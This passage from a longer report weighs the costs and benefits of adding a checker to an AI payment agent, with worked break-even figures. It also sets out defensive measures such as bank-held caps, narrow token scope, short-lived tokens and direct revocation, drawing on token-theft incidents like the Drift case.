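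In its assessment, KPMG didn't rate how likely or serious each risk was, so a reader can't tell whether weak authentication matters more than careless consent. It also left outsourced service providers to later assessments, because detailed rules would cover them. Drift was a supplier of this general kind, with access to many companies' records. An assessment that looks only at the bank and the firm instructing it can therefore miss the place where one break-in would do the most damage.

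### A break-even test

The split pays for itself if the losses it prevents are larger than the expected losses through the new routes plus the cost of running it. For each payment:

error rate × loss per error × share of errors caught > chance of a breach × loss from a breach + running cost

Suppose the agent gets 2% of payments wrong, and each error costs an average of €500 because the manufacturer can recover most duplicate payments and wrong amounts. Suppose also that the checker catches 54% of the errors, like the earlier hypothetical checker with a large shared blind spot. The split then saves 0.02 × €500 × 0.54 = €5.40 per payment on average.

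Suppose also that each payment has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a breach through the new routes, and that running the split costs €0.30. The table shows the result for two sizes of breach. All these figures are illustrative, because nobody has published real ones for payments by AI agents.

| Per payment | Breach costs €200,000 | Breach costs €1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Losses prevented | €5.40 | €5.40 |
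| Expected loss from a breach | €2.00 | €10.00 |
| Running cost | €0.30 | €0.30 |
| Result | €3.10 gain | €4.90 loss |

The split becomes a net loss when a breach costs more than €510,000. A better checker can raise this threshold, but not enough to justify the split in the second column, where it costs €10.30. Without the blind spot, the checker would catch 90% of errors and save €9.00. A perfect checker would save €10.00.

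The running cost has to include the time people spend reviewing flagged payments. The earlier checker flagged 206 of 10,000 payments. At 6.4 minutes per review and €40 an hour, reviews cost about €0.09 per payment, averaged over all 10,000 payments, which leaves €0.21 for software and other costs.

The risk of a breach depends more on time than on the number of payments, because an intruder may enter a payment firm's systems whether or not the manufacturer pays anyone that day. The figures above simplify this by treating a breach as a risk of each payment. If the manufacturer makes 10,000 payments a year, they amount to about a 10% chance of a breach each year. A smaller company with 1,000 payments might face the same annual risk but save only a tenth as much, or €5,400 a year. Its expected loss would be around €20,000 a year if a breach cost it as much as it costs the manufacturer. Companies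 with few payments may therefore do better with a person approving each one.

### Why rare breaches decide the result

The manufacturer can measure the savings quite well because it sees around 200 errors a year, but it can learn very little about breaches from its yearly results. In about nine years out of ten, there will be no breach, and the split will appear to have gained the manufacturer €51,000 after running costs. That figure will be the same whether a breach would cost €200,000 or €1 million.

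A long period without a breach is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a breach would cost €1 million, the split is worthwhile only if the chance of a breach is below about 1 in 196,000 per payment. To be 95% confident of that from experience alone, the manufacturer would need around 590,000 consecutive payments without a breach, which would take 59 years.

The average cost also depends heavily on the worst cases. Suppose nine out of ten breaches cost €20,000 each and the tenth costs €1.82 million. The average is €200,000, and the large breach accounts for 91% of it. Someone who had seen only the nine smaller breaches would underestimate the average by a factor of ten.

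Shared intermediaries make large losses more likely, partly because a company that holds tokens for 700 customers is a far more valuable target than any one of them. If all 700 lost €200,000 each at once, the total would be €140 million, probably more than a small software company or its insurer could pay. PSD2 would still require a bank to refund an unauthorised payment, but the bank might recover very little from a bankrupt payment firm.

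Using an intermediary could still reduce the expected loss, even though its worst case is larger. A specialist firm can afford security staff that the manufacturer can't, so a breach there may be less likely than one on the manufacturer's own server. The cases from 2025 and 2026 can't settle this, because they leave out the intermediaries that nobody broke into. They do suggest that a buyer should ask an intermediary how much a successful attacker could reach, as well as how good its defences are.

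### Making a breach smaller

The chance of a breach is hard to estimate, so the manufacturer has more to gain from limiting the loss a breach can cause. The most effective measure for payments is a cap held by the executor, here the bank, because an intruder at the payment firm could change a cap kept there. If the bank enforces the €20,000 monthly limit, a thief with the payment firm's tokens can take at most €20,000 from the manufacturer in a month. The expected loss then falls to €0.20 per payment, and the split gains €4.90 instead of losing that amount.

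A cap for each customer doesn't limit the total, so a thief with 700 customers' tokens could still take €14 million. The bank could also limit sudden increases in payments from any one intermediary, but this could hold up genuine payments at the end of the month.

Caps on money also don't protect data, which was the main loss in the Drift theft. Narrowing the scope of access helps protect it. A website chatbot may need to create or look up a support case, but it probably doesn't need to copy all of them. Cloudflare now recommends giving outside applications only the access they need and watching for unusually large exports. Cornelißen advises customers of other hosts to check whether they can restrict a token to one project or to read-only access. Many customers can't restrict tokens themselves if the executor offers only one type.

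Short-lived tokens give a thief less time to use them. After the theft, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets for its connected services every week, but this might have been too slow, since the intruders took less than five days from first entry to final copy. A token that expires after an hour is much better, unless the thief also steals the refresh token, a second credential that a program uses to get new ones. The Drift thieves had taken refresh tokens too. An executor can make stolen tokens harder to use by accepting each one only from the network or device that normally uses it, which Cloudflare also recommends. However, these restrictions may stop a genuine agent from working when it moves to another server or fails to renew its token overnight.

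Revocation helps only once someone notices the theft. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens two days after the last known theft from a Salesforce account, and Mittwald's attacker had eight days. The manufacturer should therefore be able to revoke its agent's token directly at the bank, without waiting for the payment firm to confirm a breach. A false alarm would delay some invoices, but it would do far less harm than leaving a stolen token active over a weekend.
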